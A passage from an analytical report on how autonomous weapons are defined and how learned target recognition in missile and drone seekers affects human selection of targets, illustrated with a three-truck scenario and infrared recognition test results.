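The premises also don't specify how much the person has to understand. A gunner who locks onto a warm blob without recognising it has seen an object, marked it and fired promptly at it, so all five premises could be true of a reckless shot. Supporters can reply that the laws of war already forbid such a shot, so the definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't need to. That is fair, but it means "a human selected the target" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

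### Is choosing the target enough?

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz's 2015 paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is the best-known defence of the classification. It defines an autonomous weapon as one intended to engage targets without a human having decided to engage those specific targets. On this view, a Javelin gunner has made that decision and the tracker only carries it out. The gunner can't recall the missile after launch, but nobody can recall a rifle bullet or an artillery shell either, and people don't call a rifle autonomous for that reason.

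The comparison with a bullet is good for a short flight but weaker for a long one. A bullet arrives almost at once where the rifle was pointing. A homing missile follows its target, so on a long flight it may explode in a place the operator never looked at.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes ask for more than human selection in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. They want predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result. Javelin meets the information requirement reasonably well if the gunner has used the better sight, but it gives the gunner no chance to intervene after launch.

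If every weapon had to allow intervention until impact, the standard would rule out artillery shells as well as Javelin. Roff and Moyes avoid this result because they also look for control in a weapon's design, the planning of attacks and accountability afterwards. Someone applying their approach could accept a 14-second flight over open desert and reject a much longer one over a town, even with the same missile.

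The chance to intervene is also less useful when the operator learns nothing new during the flight, which is why the Apache gunner's control of his two Hellfires saved nobody. Roff and Moyes can answer that this was a failure of information, which is also on their list. Still, the case suggests that a better look before firing may prevent more mistakes than a few extra seconds of control.

American policy does not specify how much human control is required. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left this phrase vague on purpose because the right level depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". In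 September 2026, Turkey similarly put on record that the Geneva text should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Horowitz and Kahn now argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous. This approach suits missiles locked before launch, because a person chooses the target and a machine carries out the rest of the attack. But a ban or restriction needs a boundary, so lawyers would still have to decide where on the scale it applies.

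### Older than the debate

Walleye entered service 45 years before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy, Maverick 40 years before and Javelin 16. States took up the subject under the weapons convention only in 2013. By then, armed forces had spent decades training with these weapons, and few governments would have supported a definition that classed them with killer robots.

The age of the weapons alone doesn't show that officials drew the definitions around them. Someone who had never heard of Javelin might also start by asking who chooses the target, and would reach the same answer. Other parts of the directive, such as the basket clause, are harder to explain this way. Under that clause, a weapon qualifies because its users' tactics will probably put the right target in front of it. This is an odd way to define human selection, but it makes sense if the aim was to cover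 homing missiles that the forces already had.

The rules on senior review fit the same explanation. They exempt autonomous weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden, large-scale attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. This description closely matches the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which Horowitz and Kahn date to the 1980s. Under the directive, such weapons count as selecting their own targets but are still exempt from the review.

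Scharre and Horowitz, who defended the classification, also helped to write it. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his commentary on the new version (Scharre 2023), and CSIS names Horowitz as the Pentagon official responsible for the revision. They know better than most people what the definitions were for, but they are not independent judges of whether the definitions draw the line in the right place.

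In a second paper from 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre argued that any standard of human control should account for how people control the weapons they already use. Otherwise it might condemn most of modern warfare and show little about what is new in autonomous weapons.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts see a danger in using existing weapons as the baseline. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defence systems have left many operators with a minimal role in deciding what to shoot at. Because states kept using these systems without much objection, this became an accepted standard of human control, although nobody had openly debated whether it was good enough.

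Their evidence doesn't apply directly to Javelin. An air defence operator may have seconds to approve or stop the system's choice, while a Javelin gunner searches for the target and chooses it. But the process they describe can also work through definitions. The Pentagon puts a missile locked onto one tank in the same class as a missile that looks for its target after launch. A reader who associates "semi-autonomous" with the first may accept the second without noticing how much less its operator has seen.

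The Geneva talks are evidence that this process is not inevitable. Some delegations wanted to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function, which could have let a government exclude a weapon by calling it something else. The experts defined them by capability instead, even though that definition covers some weapons that armed forces already own, such as Harpy.

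## Where learned recognition can enter a locked seeker

The Geneva definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, so new software can change whether a weapon meets it even if the operator's routine stays the same. Learned recognition is software that sorts objects in a picture into classes such as tank or truck, using a model trained on labelled examples. Engineers can use it for six tasks in a locked seeker: suggesting targets to the operator, fitting the track gate, holding the track as the view changes, finding the target again after a break-lock, choosing the aim point, and choosing among several objects after launch.

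Some weapons recognised types of target without machine learning. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that Harpy has attacked radars at unknown locations since the 1990s, and the original Brimstone looked for vehicles in radar images. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes target recognition as an old military idea that AI has improved and made cheaper. Harpy can find only transmitting radars, but a trained model can look for a truck in an ordinary camera picture. One Ukrainian company's guidance module, with a camera, a small computer and software, costs about $50 to $100.

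### Three trucks on a road

Suppose an operator sees three trucks of the same model driving in a column, locks a missile onto the front one and fires. During the flight the two rear trucks stop, while the front one keeps driving at 18 kilometres an hour. When it is 10 metres ahead of the middle truck, smoke drifts across the road and hides all three for two seconds.

The front truck covers another 10 metres in that time. When the smoke clears, the spot where the tracker last found it is empty road. The marked truck is now 10 metres ahead of that spot, and an identical truck is 10 metres behind it. The operator had a reason to choose the front truck; perhaps the middle one was carrying prisoners.

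### Suggesting a truck, then framing it

An operator without recognition software searches the road, sees that the objects are trucks and picks one. Recognition software draws a box around anything that looks like a truck, and the operator accepts or rejects the box. The operator still chooses the target, but the software selects which objects to suggest. It may box a farmer's truck, and an operator in a hurry may accept it. It may also box only the rear two of three trucks, and an operator used to the boxes may not look for the third.

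MBDA's Ground Warden is an aid of this kind for the Akeron MP missile. Valpolini (2024), in *Eurosatory 2024*, describes a simulation where a first missile flew towards a village and its camera picked up objects hidden from the launch post. The software flagged them as possible targets, and the commander confirmed or rejected them on a tablet. When the gunner fired a second missile, the software matched that missile's picture with the earlier images and drew a red square around the confirmed target to help the gunner lock on.

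The commander and the gunner see different images, so the software matches the truck in one to the truck in the other. If it draws the red square around the middle truck by mistake, the gunner may lock onto that truck, believing the commander approved it. Maverick crews ran a similar risk when a badly aligned sensor pointed the missile at the wrong vehicle, but they had no red square marking that vehicle as confirmed.

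Most of the evidence for Ground Warden comes from its maker. Laurent Duport, who led the programme, told Breaking Defense (2024) that it kept a human in the loop because AI was "not yet mature enough". In June 2025 the French procurement agency hired NEODE Systems, an MBDA subsidiary that Duport now runs, to demonstrate Ground Warden. Army Technology reported that the tests were to include several missile firings before the end of that year. No results seem to be public.

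The US Army used aided target recognition in ATLAS, a prototype for the guns of armoured vehicles. SDQuebec describes a constantly rotating infrared sensor on top of the turret that scanned the battlefield. According to The EurAsian Times, the purpose was to help people notice threats they had missed and decide which to deal with first. But an Army official quoted in The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare* said that the algorithm "makes a decision on whether that is a target", turns the weapon towards it and selects the ammunition. This leaves the gunner less to decide than if the system only marked the target on a screen.

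The National Interest also claims that such software can tell an allied tank from a Russian one in seconds. The Army's later experiments were much more modest. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that soldiers used recognition software in exercises by the 4th Infantry Division in late 2025, and that the division's commander said it could recognize a tank. According to Breaking Defense, the software identified one target, and the Army still hoped to make it tell several apart.

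iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* adds that the models learned to recognise old vehicles left on the range, label them as tanks and generate orders to fire on them. This is a convenient way to test the chain from picture to order. In combat, though, a wreck is one of the things that the software should reject.

The Army is also working on target recognition for the small drones that infantry squads carry (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

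Software can also fit the track gate. A Javelin gunner sizes the gate by hand and can reject a bad fit. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck in the picture and flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck, and software kept adjusting the square to the truck's outline as it moved. This should prevent errors from a gate that contains too much road or stays on only part of the hull.

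It also means a rough mark can be enough, because the software then infers which object the operator meant. Suppose two trucks are 10 metres apart and the software chooses the one nearer to the mark. If the mark is more than five metres off towards the other truck, the software selects the wrong one. At two kilometres, five metres is about nine pixels in Javelin's seeker. A classical tracker given the same mark might lock onto the road between the trucks, and the gunner could see the mistake. The learned tracker would show a neat square around the wrong truck, which would be harder to notice.

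*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* quotes a Ukrainian drone operator, Mex, on software of this sort. He said the system had learned what cars and motorcycles look like, so if he set a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", it would adjust to the car. He may have meant that the drone was that far from the car when he marked it, in which case the software only made small corrections to his mark. But if the mark itself could be kilometres from the car, the software was searching for a car and the operator had chosen little more than an area. The Gaze interprets the remark in roughly the second way, treating the point as an approximate waypoint that the drone refines once it sees the target.

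### Keeping hold as the view changes

The operator marks a truck before launch, and during the flight the tracker has to find it in each new image. A classical tracker's stored image patch goes out of date as the truck turns or the missile's view shifts to its roof, but constantly updating the patch can let it drift onto the road.

A model that has learned how trucks look from many sides can recognise the truck from above even though the operator marked its side. It can also pull the track back to the truck when the track starts to drift onto the road. But the model recognises trucks in general, and the middle truck fits as well as the front one. If the two overlap in the picture for a moment, the track can switch from one to the other without any drop in the model's confidence.

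Infrared pictures make this worse. In *Learning Deep Multi-Level Similarity for Thermal Infrared Object Tracking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) explain that objects in them have no colour and little texture, so a tracker struggles to distinguish two objects of the same class. They found that a tracker needs to compare fine local detail as well as the general kind of object. A learned tracker can therefore keep following the same truck, but only if its designers aim for that.

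A Russian attack drone, the Lancet-3, may have lost its track in combat. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage published in January 2024 in which the drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The footage can't show why, but Western experts doubted how much the Lancet could recognise, so the fault may have been in an ordinary tracker, like those of the Mavericks that followed hot spots in Utah.

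It is unclear whether Javelin will get learned tracking. Kratos (2026) announced in August that it had a US Army contract to develop a new infrared seeker for the missile, mainly to replace ageing parts. Spider's Web's *Javelin dostanie nowe oczy. Stara technologia zaczyna przeszkadzać* (2026) reports that the gunner will still lock on before launch and that nobody has published the seeker's detailed specifications. Locking on before launch does not rule out learned tracking, because a gunner could follow the same steps whether the seeker stores an image patch or recognises tanks.

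### When the smoke clears

The outcome after the smoke depends heavily on how far the software searches. A classical tracker that searches within five metres of the truck's last position finds only road. The missile then probably hits the road, missing its target but leaving the middle truck undamaged if the warhead's effects don't reach it.

If the classical tracker searches within 15 metres, it finds both the front truck and the middle one. Its stored patch may match either almost equally well, so it too can end up on the wrong truck.

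A learned tracker that searches the whole picture for "a truck" finds all three. Suppose it scores the rear truck 0.91, the middle one 0.94 and the front one 0.93, where a score near 1 means that the object looks very much like a truck. The tracker picks the middle truck, perhaps only because some smoke still hangs over the front one. The missile then turns towards a truck that nobody marked, even though the software is working as designed.

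Better software would also use data from before the smoke. The marked truck was moving and the others had stopped, so the software could predict that it would be further along the road. That would give the right answer here because the software is again searching for one particular truck, with recognition as an aid.

If the front truck turns off behind a building during the two seconds, the classical tracker with the narrow search finds nothing and misses. The learned tracker still finds the other two trucks and locks onto one of them, unless its designers have programmed it to stop. The same search that lets it recover from smoke also lets it attack a truck nobody marked. A test that counted any hit on a truck as a success would record hitting the wrong truck as an improvement.

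The makers of Ukrainian guidance modules mostly advertise recovery from a different problem, the loss of the radio link. Khomenko and Frolova, in *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System*, relay a claim by TAF Drones that its module can stay on the target or complete the mission after the operator loses control. The drone's camera may still have a clear view of the truck when that happens, so a buyer or inspector can't learn from the claim which truck the drone will follow after the camera has lost sight of all three.

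### Choosing a part of the truck

Letting software choose the aim point takes the least control from the operator, because the target vehicle stays the same. If the operator has picked the front truck, the software decides only whether to hit the cab, the engine or the load. To do so by recognition, it needs a rough model of what the parts of a truck look like.

An error usually means a hit that does too little damage, but it can also mean one that does too much. If the truck is carrying fuel, a strike on the load instead of the engine could set fire to the truck beside it. An operator who chose the front truck because the explosion would be small hasn't agreed to the risk of burning a second one.

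Current drone modules seem to offer little of this precision. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, guides the drone to the vehicle but can't guarantee a strike on a particular part. If the radio link still works, the pilot can steer the drone towards a weaker spot. Ukrainian users talk of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank somewhere.

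Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine gives its heavy bombers precision without single Western guidance kit* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.5 to 2 metres for FireFly, a module that steers a bomb dropped from a large drone. A truck is about 2.5 metres wide, so a bomb that landed two metres to the side of its centre would miss it by 75 centimetres. FireFly's reported accuracy is enough to damage a truck, but not to choose between hitting its engine and its cab.

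### Launching without a marked truck

In the last case the operator chooses only an area and a kind of target, such as trucks on this stretch of road, and the software selects one of the three trucks after launch. It follows a ranking that someone wrote in advance, which might put the nearest truck first, or the largest. If the middle truck ranks highest, the missile attacks it without anyone having had a chance to notice the prisoners.

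According to TechRadar, in a test in Sweden in January 2026, a small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the company Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot with a working link stood by but did not intervene. Snow probably made the vehicles easier to find. BAE's own account of the event doesn't mention the strike.

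Missile suppliers are advertising the same ability. Chip.pl's *Oczy i komputer trafiły do pocisku. Zmiana wręcz przerażająca* (October 2026) described seekers from the American company OKSI. OKSI says they can detect, recognise and track targets and lock on after launch, and that an aircraft could send several missiles into an area, each running its own search. No combat use has been reported.

In Ukraine, ZIR System sells a module that detects targets automatically. CSIS lists the classes it can recognise, which include tanks and artillery but also infantry, minivans and civilian cars. The list alone doesn't show whether recognising a civilian car would lead a weapon to avoid it or attack it, because that depends on what the rest of the software does with each label.

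Reports about long-range drones are harder to reconcile. CSIS found in 2025 that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone used against oil refineries, flew the final approach mostly by hand. Euromaidan Press (2026) relayed a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that switch to autonomous control near the target and identify military equipment in live video. The technology may have advanced in between, or the ministry may have been describing other drones. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian expert's report of a Russian drone that selects its own targets and strikes without human authorisation, but the report comes from Russia's opponent and the drone is still in trials.

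### Results from Ukraine

Most of the Ukrainian modules still rely on a person to mark the target. The pilot flies a small attack drone towards the front, finds a vehicle in the camera picture and locks on, and the software flies the rest of the way. Unlike a Javelin gunner, the pilot chooses the target after launch, with a closer view of it. FireFly is even more like the original Walleye, because the operator locks on to the target before releasing the bomb.

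Many of these products are labelled "AI", but that doesn't prove they recognise anything. Stepanenko defines the "machine vision" on such drones as the ability to store an image of a target and stay locked onto it. A correlation tracker from the 1970s fits that definition. She adds that these drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

The most quoted result is that automatic guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS got these figures from interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, so they are informed estimates rather than results from a controlled test. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without automatic guidance, so their success rate would roughly double. Much of the improvement probably comes from drones being able to keep flying through jamming, which requires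 a good tracker but no recognition.

RBC-Ukraine, relaying Le Monde, reports that all of the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets, but ten launches are too few to establish a reliable hit rate. A module that hit 75 per cent of the time would hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 such trials. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* cites a Forbes article in which the claimed hit rate was 80 per cent and human pilots still did better.

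Stepanenko is more sceptical than CSIS. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on the short-range drones used at the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Different cameras may explain some of the gap, but a manufacturer who admits to problems with this technology is more credible than one who is selling it.

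Both armies also turned to drones that trail an optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre link, and it lets a person keep control until impact. If jamming is the main problem, a fibre solves it without recognition software.

None of the published rates show how often a drone hit a vehicle other than the one the pilot marked. In the three-truck scene, a strike on the middle truck would probably count as a success. The pilot may not know which truck the drone hit, because jamming or low altitude often cuts off the picture before impact.

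The number of these drones is also uncertain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its total, and an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that it wanted to raise that share to half in 2025. The software company NORDA Dynamics told Reuters that it had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software, according to The Christian Science Monitor. With that software, a pilot selects the target through the drone's camera and the drone completes the flight.

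## How reliably learned recognition works on seeker imagery

Laboratory tests on infrared images measure how often software identifies objects correctly, which the success rates from Ukraine can't show because they count hits. Researchers give a trained model images of known vehicles and count its right and wrong labels. The best scores are almost perfect, but they can fall by more than half when the test images differ from the ones the model learned from.

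### Half a kilometre further away

The US Army's night-vision laboratory shot the best-known public collection of infrared footage of military vehicles. Researchers call it DSIAC, after the Pentagon information centre that distributes it. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists its ten targets: seven military vehicles, an artillery piece, a pickup and an SUV. The vehicles drove in circles in a desert at 10 miles an hour, by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres.

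In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) adapted a widely used object detector to these images. They chose four targets: a T-72 tank, a Soviet-designed wheeled armoured vehicle, the pickup and the SUV. They trained the model on day and night images taken at 1 to 2.5 kilometres, then tested it on other images from those distances and on images from 3 kilometres.

Their main score, mean average precision, combines recall, the share of the vehicles that the model finds, with precision, the share of its labels that are right. A label counts as right only if the model's box overlaps the true one well enough. A model can find more vehicles by accepting labels it is less certain of, but a larger share of its labels is then usually wrong. The score averages precision over the range of recall, and then over the types of vehicle.

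The model scored 99.6 per cent at the familiar distances but only 37.7 per cent at 3 kilometres, where the unmodified detector scored about 26 per cent.

At 3 kilometres, the model recognised the T-72 best, probably because it is large and hot. The model found 62 per cent of the T-72s, and 70 per cent of its "T-72" labels were right, compared with only 28 per cent of its "pickup" labels. A wrong label might be on another vehicle or on bare ground, and the difference matters a great deal for a weapon.

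Size alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only a sixth narrower than at 2.5, and during training the software randomly shrank and enlarged the pictures by up to 30 per cent, which should have prepared the model for that change. Safdar and colleagues also mention lost detail and a changed background. The model may have learned something about the ground around the vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves.

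A comparison table in the same paper gives a higher figure of 85.5 per cent, after training at 1 to 2 kilometres and testing at 2.5 to 3.5. The table lists it beside a result from earlier researchers who, according to the text, mostly detected vehicles without identifying them. The 85.5 per cent may also be for detection, which is the easier task.

The table also suggests that movement can be a more reliable clue than shape at a new distance. An older detector that examined single images scored 96 per cent at 4 to 4.5 kilometres but under 4 per cent at the new distance of 5 kilometres. MTINet, a network from a study of moving vehicles in video, scored 95 per cent at that distance. But Safdar and colleagues warn that some methods of this kind assume a consistent background. That assumption is hard to meet in flight because the missile's camera is moving.

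### Frames a thirtieth of a second apart

The way researchers split a video between training and test sets can also produce a high score at familiar distances. The DSIAC films have 30 frames a second, and a vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour travels about 15 centimetres between frames. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the model is tested on a picture almost identical to one it was trained on.

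*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) warns that this practice, common in work on DSIAC, can produce unrealistically high scores. Safdar and colleagues don't describe any step to keep neighbouring frames apart, so their 99.6 per cent may be partly due to it.

Mital and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, divided the night images by viewing angle instead. A model trained on vehicles seen roughly from the front or rear scored 90.0 per cent on vehicles seen roughly from the side. Adding computer-generated infrared pictures, including side views, raised this to 94.6 per cent. A much larger version of the model scored only 89.6 per cent with the same training pictures, so more computing power did not make up for limited data.

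The added pictures also caused new mistakes. In 57 cases the model labelled the SUV as a BTR-70, an eight-wheeled armoured carrier. The researchers traced this to the SUV's warm bonnet, which at certain angles looked like the carrier's hot exhaust. After they made the artificial SUV look more like the real one, the number of these errors fell to 24.

Developers can therefore find a particular error and reduce it, but a vote among a seeker's pictures may not correct an error that depends on viewing direction. A missile's camera might take 400 pictures during a flight, but if the bonnet looks like an exhaust from the direction of approach, the missile may get the same wrong answer in most of them.

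### Other cameras and other heights

All of the DSIAC tests use one site and one camera. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), of the Dutch institute TNO, tested a detector with both changed in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained it on three sets of infrared drone images and tested it on two others. The detector only had to find vehicles and did not have to distinguish a car from a tank.

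On the first new set, which resembled the training pictures, it scored 50.8, rising to 67.5 after the researchers added training pictures from that set. On the second, filmed from a height of 5 to 20 metres instead of mostly 40 to 120, it scored 25.6 without such pictures and 52.3 with them. Unfamiliar conditions lowered the detector's score by about a quarter on the first set and half on the second.

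These scores are lower than Safdar's partly because the measure is stricter. Eker and colleagues averaged over several standards of overlap, from 50 to 95 per cent. Suppose a vehicle fills 12 pixels by 4, and the model draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far to the right. The model's box and the correct box share 40 pixels and together cover 56, an overlap of 71 per cent. That passes the lowest standard but fails most of the others, even though the model has clearly found the vehicle.

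The second set was harder because the drone flew lower, which made the vehicles larger and changed the angle of view. A missile's view of its target changes in both ways on every flight. A model trained only on small, distant vehicles could therefore become less reliable as the missile gets closer, even though the picture becomes clearer to a person.

Ordinary photographs help a little. Eker and colleagues used software to turn colour pictures from the two new places into imitation infrared. The best result on the low-altitude set was 41.6, well short of what real infrared pictures achieved. A colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine has been running or how long the sun has been on a roof.

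False detections can rise even more steeply than missed ones. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports tests on several collections of images of drones in flight. On one collection, 3 per cent of detections were false when the model had trained on that collection, and 76 per cent were false when it had trained on others. Drones are smaller than trucks and usually have a simpler background, so these figures don't apply directly to vehicles.

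An October 2026 survey, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness across a much wider field. It covers models that detect objects only a few pixels across, usually without classifying them. Learned models have overtaken older hand-designed methods on the standard tests, but they do worse in scenes unlike their training data. The older methods are less accurate in complicated scenes but more robust and easier to interpret. The survey also criticises the usual practice of training and testing on the same dataset, because it doesn't show how well a model works in different scenes.

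More varied training data can help. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that some models trained on a collection with difficult ground scenes, such as woods and buildings, did better on a mostly sky-filled collection than models trained on that sky-filled collection. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a new method prevented more than half of the false alarms on unfamiliar collections.

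The best result in a place the software had not been trained on comes from satellite pictures. Chern, Groener and colleagues (2020), in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)*, describe Lockheed Martin software that finds gas and oil wells. It learned from wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, and found 90 per cent of the wells in test images from those regions. It also found 90 per cent in North Dakota, which was not in its training data, and 85 per cent of its detections there were correct.

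The North Dakota result is a counterexample to the idea that learned recognition always fails in a new place, though the test had only 44 wells. The company's analysts had spent 404 hours labelling more than 12,000 wells. Wells are not hidden from satellites, and they look much the same size in every picture. An army that wanted equally varied pictures of enemy tanks would have to obtain the tanks or film them in a war.

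### What a desert range leaves out

DSIAC includes only two civilian vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. A model can learn to distinguish a T-72 from these two without being trained on a bus, a tractor or a lorry with a crane. It may also do well on those vehicles, but a DSIAC score doesn't measure whether it does.

The vehicles in the films were also driving, so their engines were warm. Testing how the model handles a parked tank that has cooled overnight, or a burned-out one, would require other images. The lack of wrecks is especially important because a wreck can keep a tank's shape after it has stopped being a threat.

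The camera was to the side of the vehicles and slightly above them, whereas a Javelin on its steep path points down at the roof. The drone pictures show vehicles from above, but the detector that Eker and colleagues tested did not distinguish between vehicle types. So neither test shows how well a model can tell a tank from a truck during a missile's descent.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, photographed camouflaged targets from a drone in woods, grassland and built-up areas. With infrared alone, a detector found 52 per cent of the targets, and 87 per cent of its detections were correct. In one example it missed a metal tank, because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings. The target classes include a "plastic tank", so at least some of the targets were presumably models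 or decoys.

Adding two other kinds of camera raised the share found to 70 per cent. It affected false detections much less, and 90 per cent of the combined system's detections were right. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so even these results are for fairly familiar scenes.

### Two military vehicles and forty others

If most of the vehicles in view are civilian, a model with a low error rate can still be wrong about half of the targets it proposes.

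Suppose software searches a scene with 2 military and 40 civilian vehicles. Assume that it detects 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly labels 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. These rates are invented for the example and don't come from a test. If $M$ is the number of military vehicles, $C$ the number of others, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of candidates that are really military is

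$$\frac{dM}{dM + fC} = \frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 40} = \frac{1.8}{3.8} \approx 47\%$$

On average the software produces 1.8 true candidates and 2.0 false ones.

Now suppose an operator has put a gate around part of the scene that contains one military vehicle and three other objects. The same software produces an average of 0.9 true candidates and 0.15 false ones, so 86 per cent of its candidates are right. The share is higher because the operator has excluded 37 of the 40 objects that could have caused a false alarm.

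The table repeats the calculation with other assumed rates. The 62 per cent in the second row is the rate at which Safdar's model found T-72s at 3 kilometres, but the false-alarm rate beside it is a guess.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right in the whole scene | Right inside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 47% | 86% |
| 62% | 15% | 17% | 58% |
| 90% | 0.24% | 95% | 99% |

To be right 95 per cent of the time in the whole scene, the software could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in 420. By a common statistical rule, testers would have to run it on about 1,270 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that it meets this standard. DSIAC has only two civilian vehicles, and filming each of them thousands of times doesn't replace testing on more vehicles.

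The 86 per cent figure applies only if the operator has framed a real target. If one gate in five contains four civilian objects and no military vehicle, the share of correct candidates falls to 82 per cent. That is still far better than an open search, so even an imperfect human lock removes many possible errors.

The lock also specifies a particular vehicle, which the calculation leaves out. The 86 per cent is the chance that the software's candidate is a military vehicle, but that vehicle may not be the one the operator meant. Only the operator's mark, and a tracker that stays with it, can distinguish identical vehicles like the three trucks on the road.

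### Software beside a gunner

Safdar and colleagues write that recognising vehicles in such cluttered pictures is prohibitively hard for human vision. That may be true of the most distant vehicles, but they tested no people. The other scores are also for software alone, so readers can't tell from them whether software or a trained gunner makes fewer mistakes.

The 99.6 per cent figure is not comparable with the 60 to 80 per cent that the Air Force claimed for Maverick pilots finding valid targets, because the pilots were flying and searching real ground under time pressure. A fair test would give gunners and software the same images for the same length of time. It would count civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones separately from missed tanks, because the first error can kill bystanders. It should also test gunners using the software, since they might catch its mistakes or start to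 trust it too much.

The US Army's public findings from its late-2025 exercises don't fill this gap, because they don't show how often the recognition software was wrong.

The friendly-fire cases are the best argument that software could reduce misidentification. On 17 February 1991 an Apache gunner who had doubts about his targets fired at a Bradley and an M113. Both types appear in another set of military infrared pictures, which *FDCT* (2025) describes as 461 matched pairs in seven classes. A model trained on those classes might have warned him that one of the vehicles looked like a Bradley. It would have classified the vehicle by shape alone, unaffected by the ground commander's confirmation of the target.

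Software used for warnings can also make more mistakes before it does harm. If gunners are about to fire at 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them friendly, and the software flags 80 per cent of the friendly vehicles and 5 per cent of the enemy ones, it gives 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. About six in seven of its warnings are then wrong, which would be intolerable in software that chose targets. But a false warning makes the gunner look again, and the correct ones could save eight crews.

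Little direct evidence supports this argument so far. The model would work from the same blurred thermal picture as the gunner, so it might fail on the same vehicles. Gunners who had received dozens of false warnings might ignore a true one. Even a correct label may not show which side a vehicle belongs to, because both sides in Ukraine use the T-72.

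## Telling a tracker from a target selector in rules and inspections

A seeker stays in the same legal class as long as a person picks its targets, however well or badly it recognises tanks. The class depends on whether engineers built the software to track targets or to select them, and almost nothing on the outside of a missile shows which.

### Six jobs, one of them disputed

The table applies the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva definition to the six jobs that learned recognition can do in a locked seeker. "Human-selected" here means semi-autonomous under the directive and outside the Geneva definition.

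| What the software does | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests targets | Human-selected | The operator can reject every suggestion |
| Fits the track gate | Human-selected | The operator can check the gate before firing |
| Holds the track | Human-selected | The software follows the object the operator marked |
| Chooses the aim point | Human-selected | The target stays the same |
| Finds a lost target again | Disputed | The software may accept an object nobody marked |
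| Chooses after launch | Autonomous, unless the operator picked a particular group | The software picks from a class of objects |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) settles most of these rows. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon use software to acquire, track and identify potential targets and to point them out, as long as an operator decides which to attack. The last row depends on whether the operator's order names a particular group ("one of those three trucks") or a class ("trucks on this road").

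The two definitions treat a search mode that is installed but switched off differently, because the directive goes by intended use and the Geneva definition by capability. The understanding that the Geneva experts' chair recorded doesn't specify what counts as a capability. Almost any missile with a camera and a reprogrammable processor could search for trucks after an update, so a workable rule would probably have to cover installed software, including modes that a setting can unlock, but not software that could be added later.

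### The truck on the far side of the smoke

In the earlier example of a column of three identical trucks, the operator marks the front one, smoke hides it for two seconds, and the software then picks up one of the trucks.

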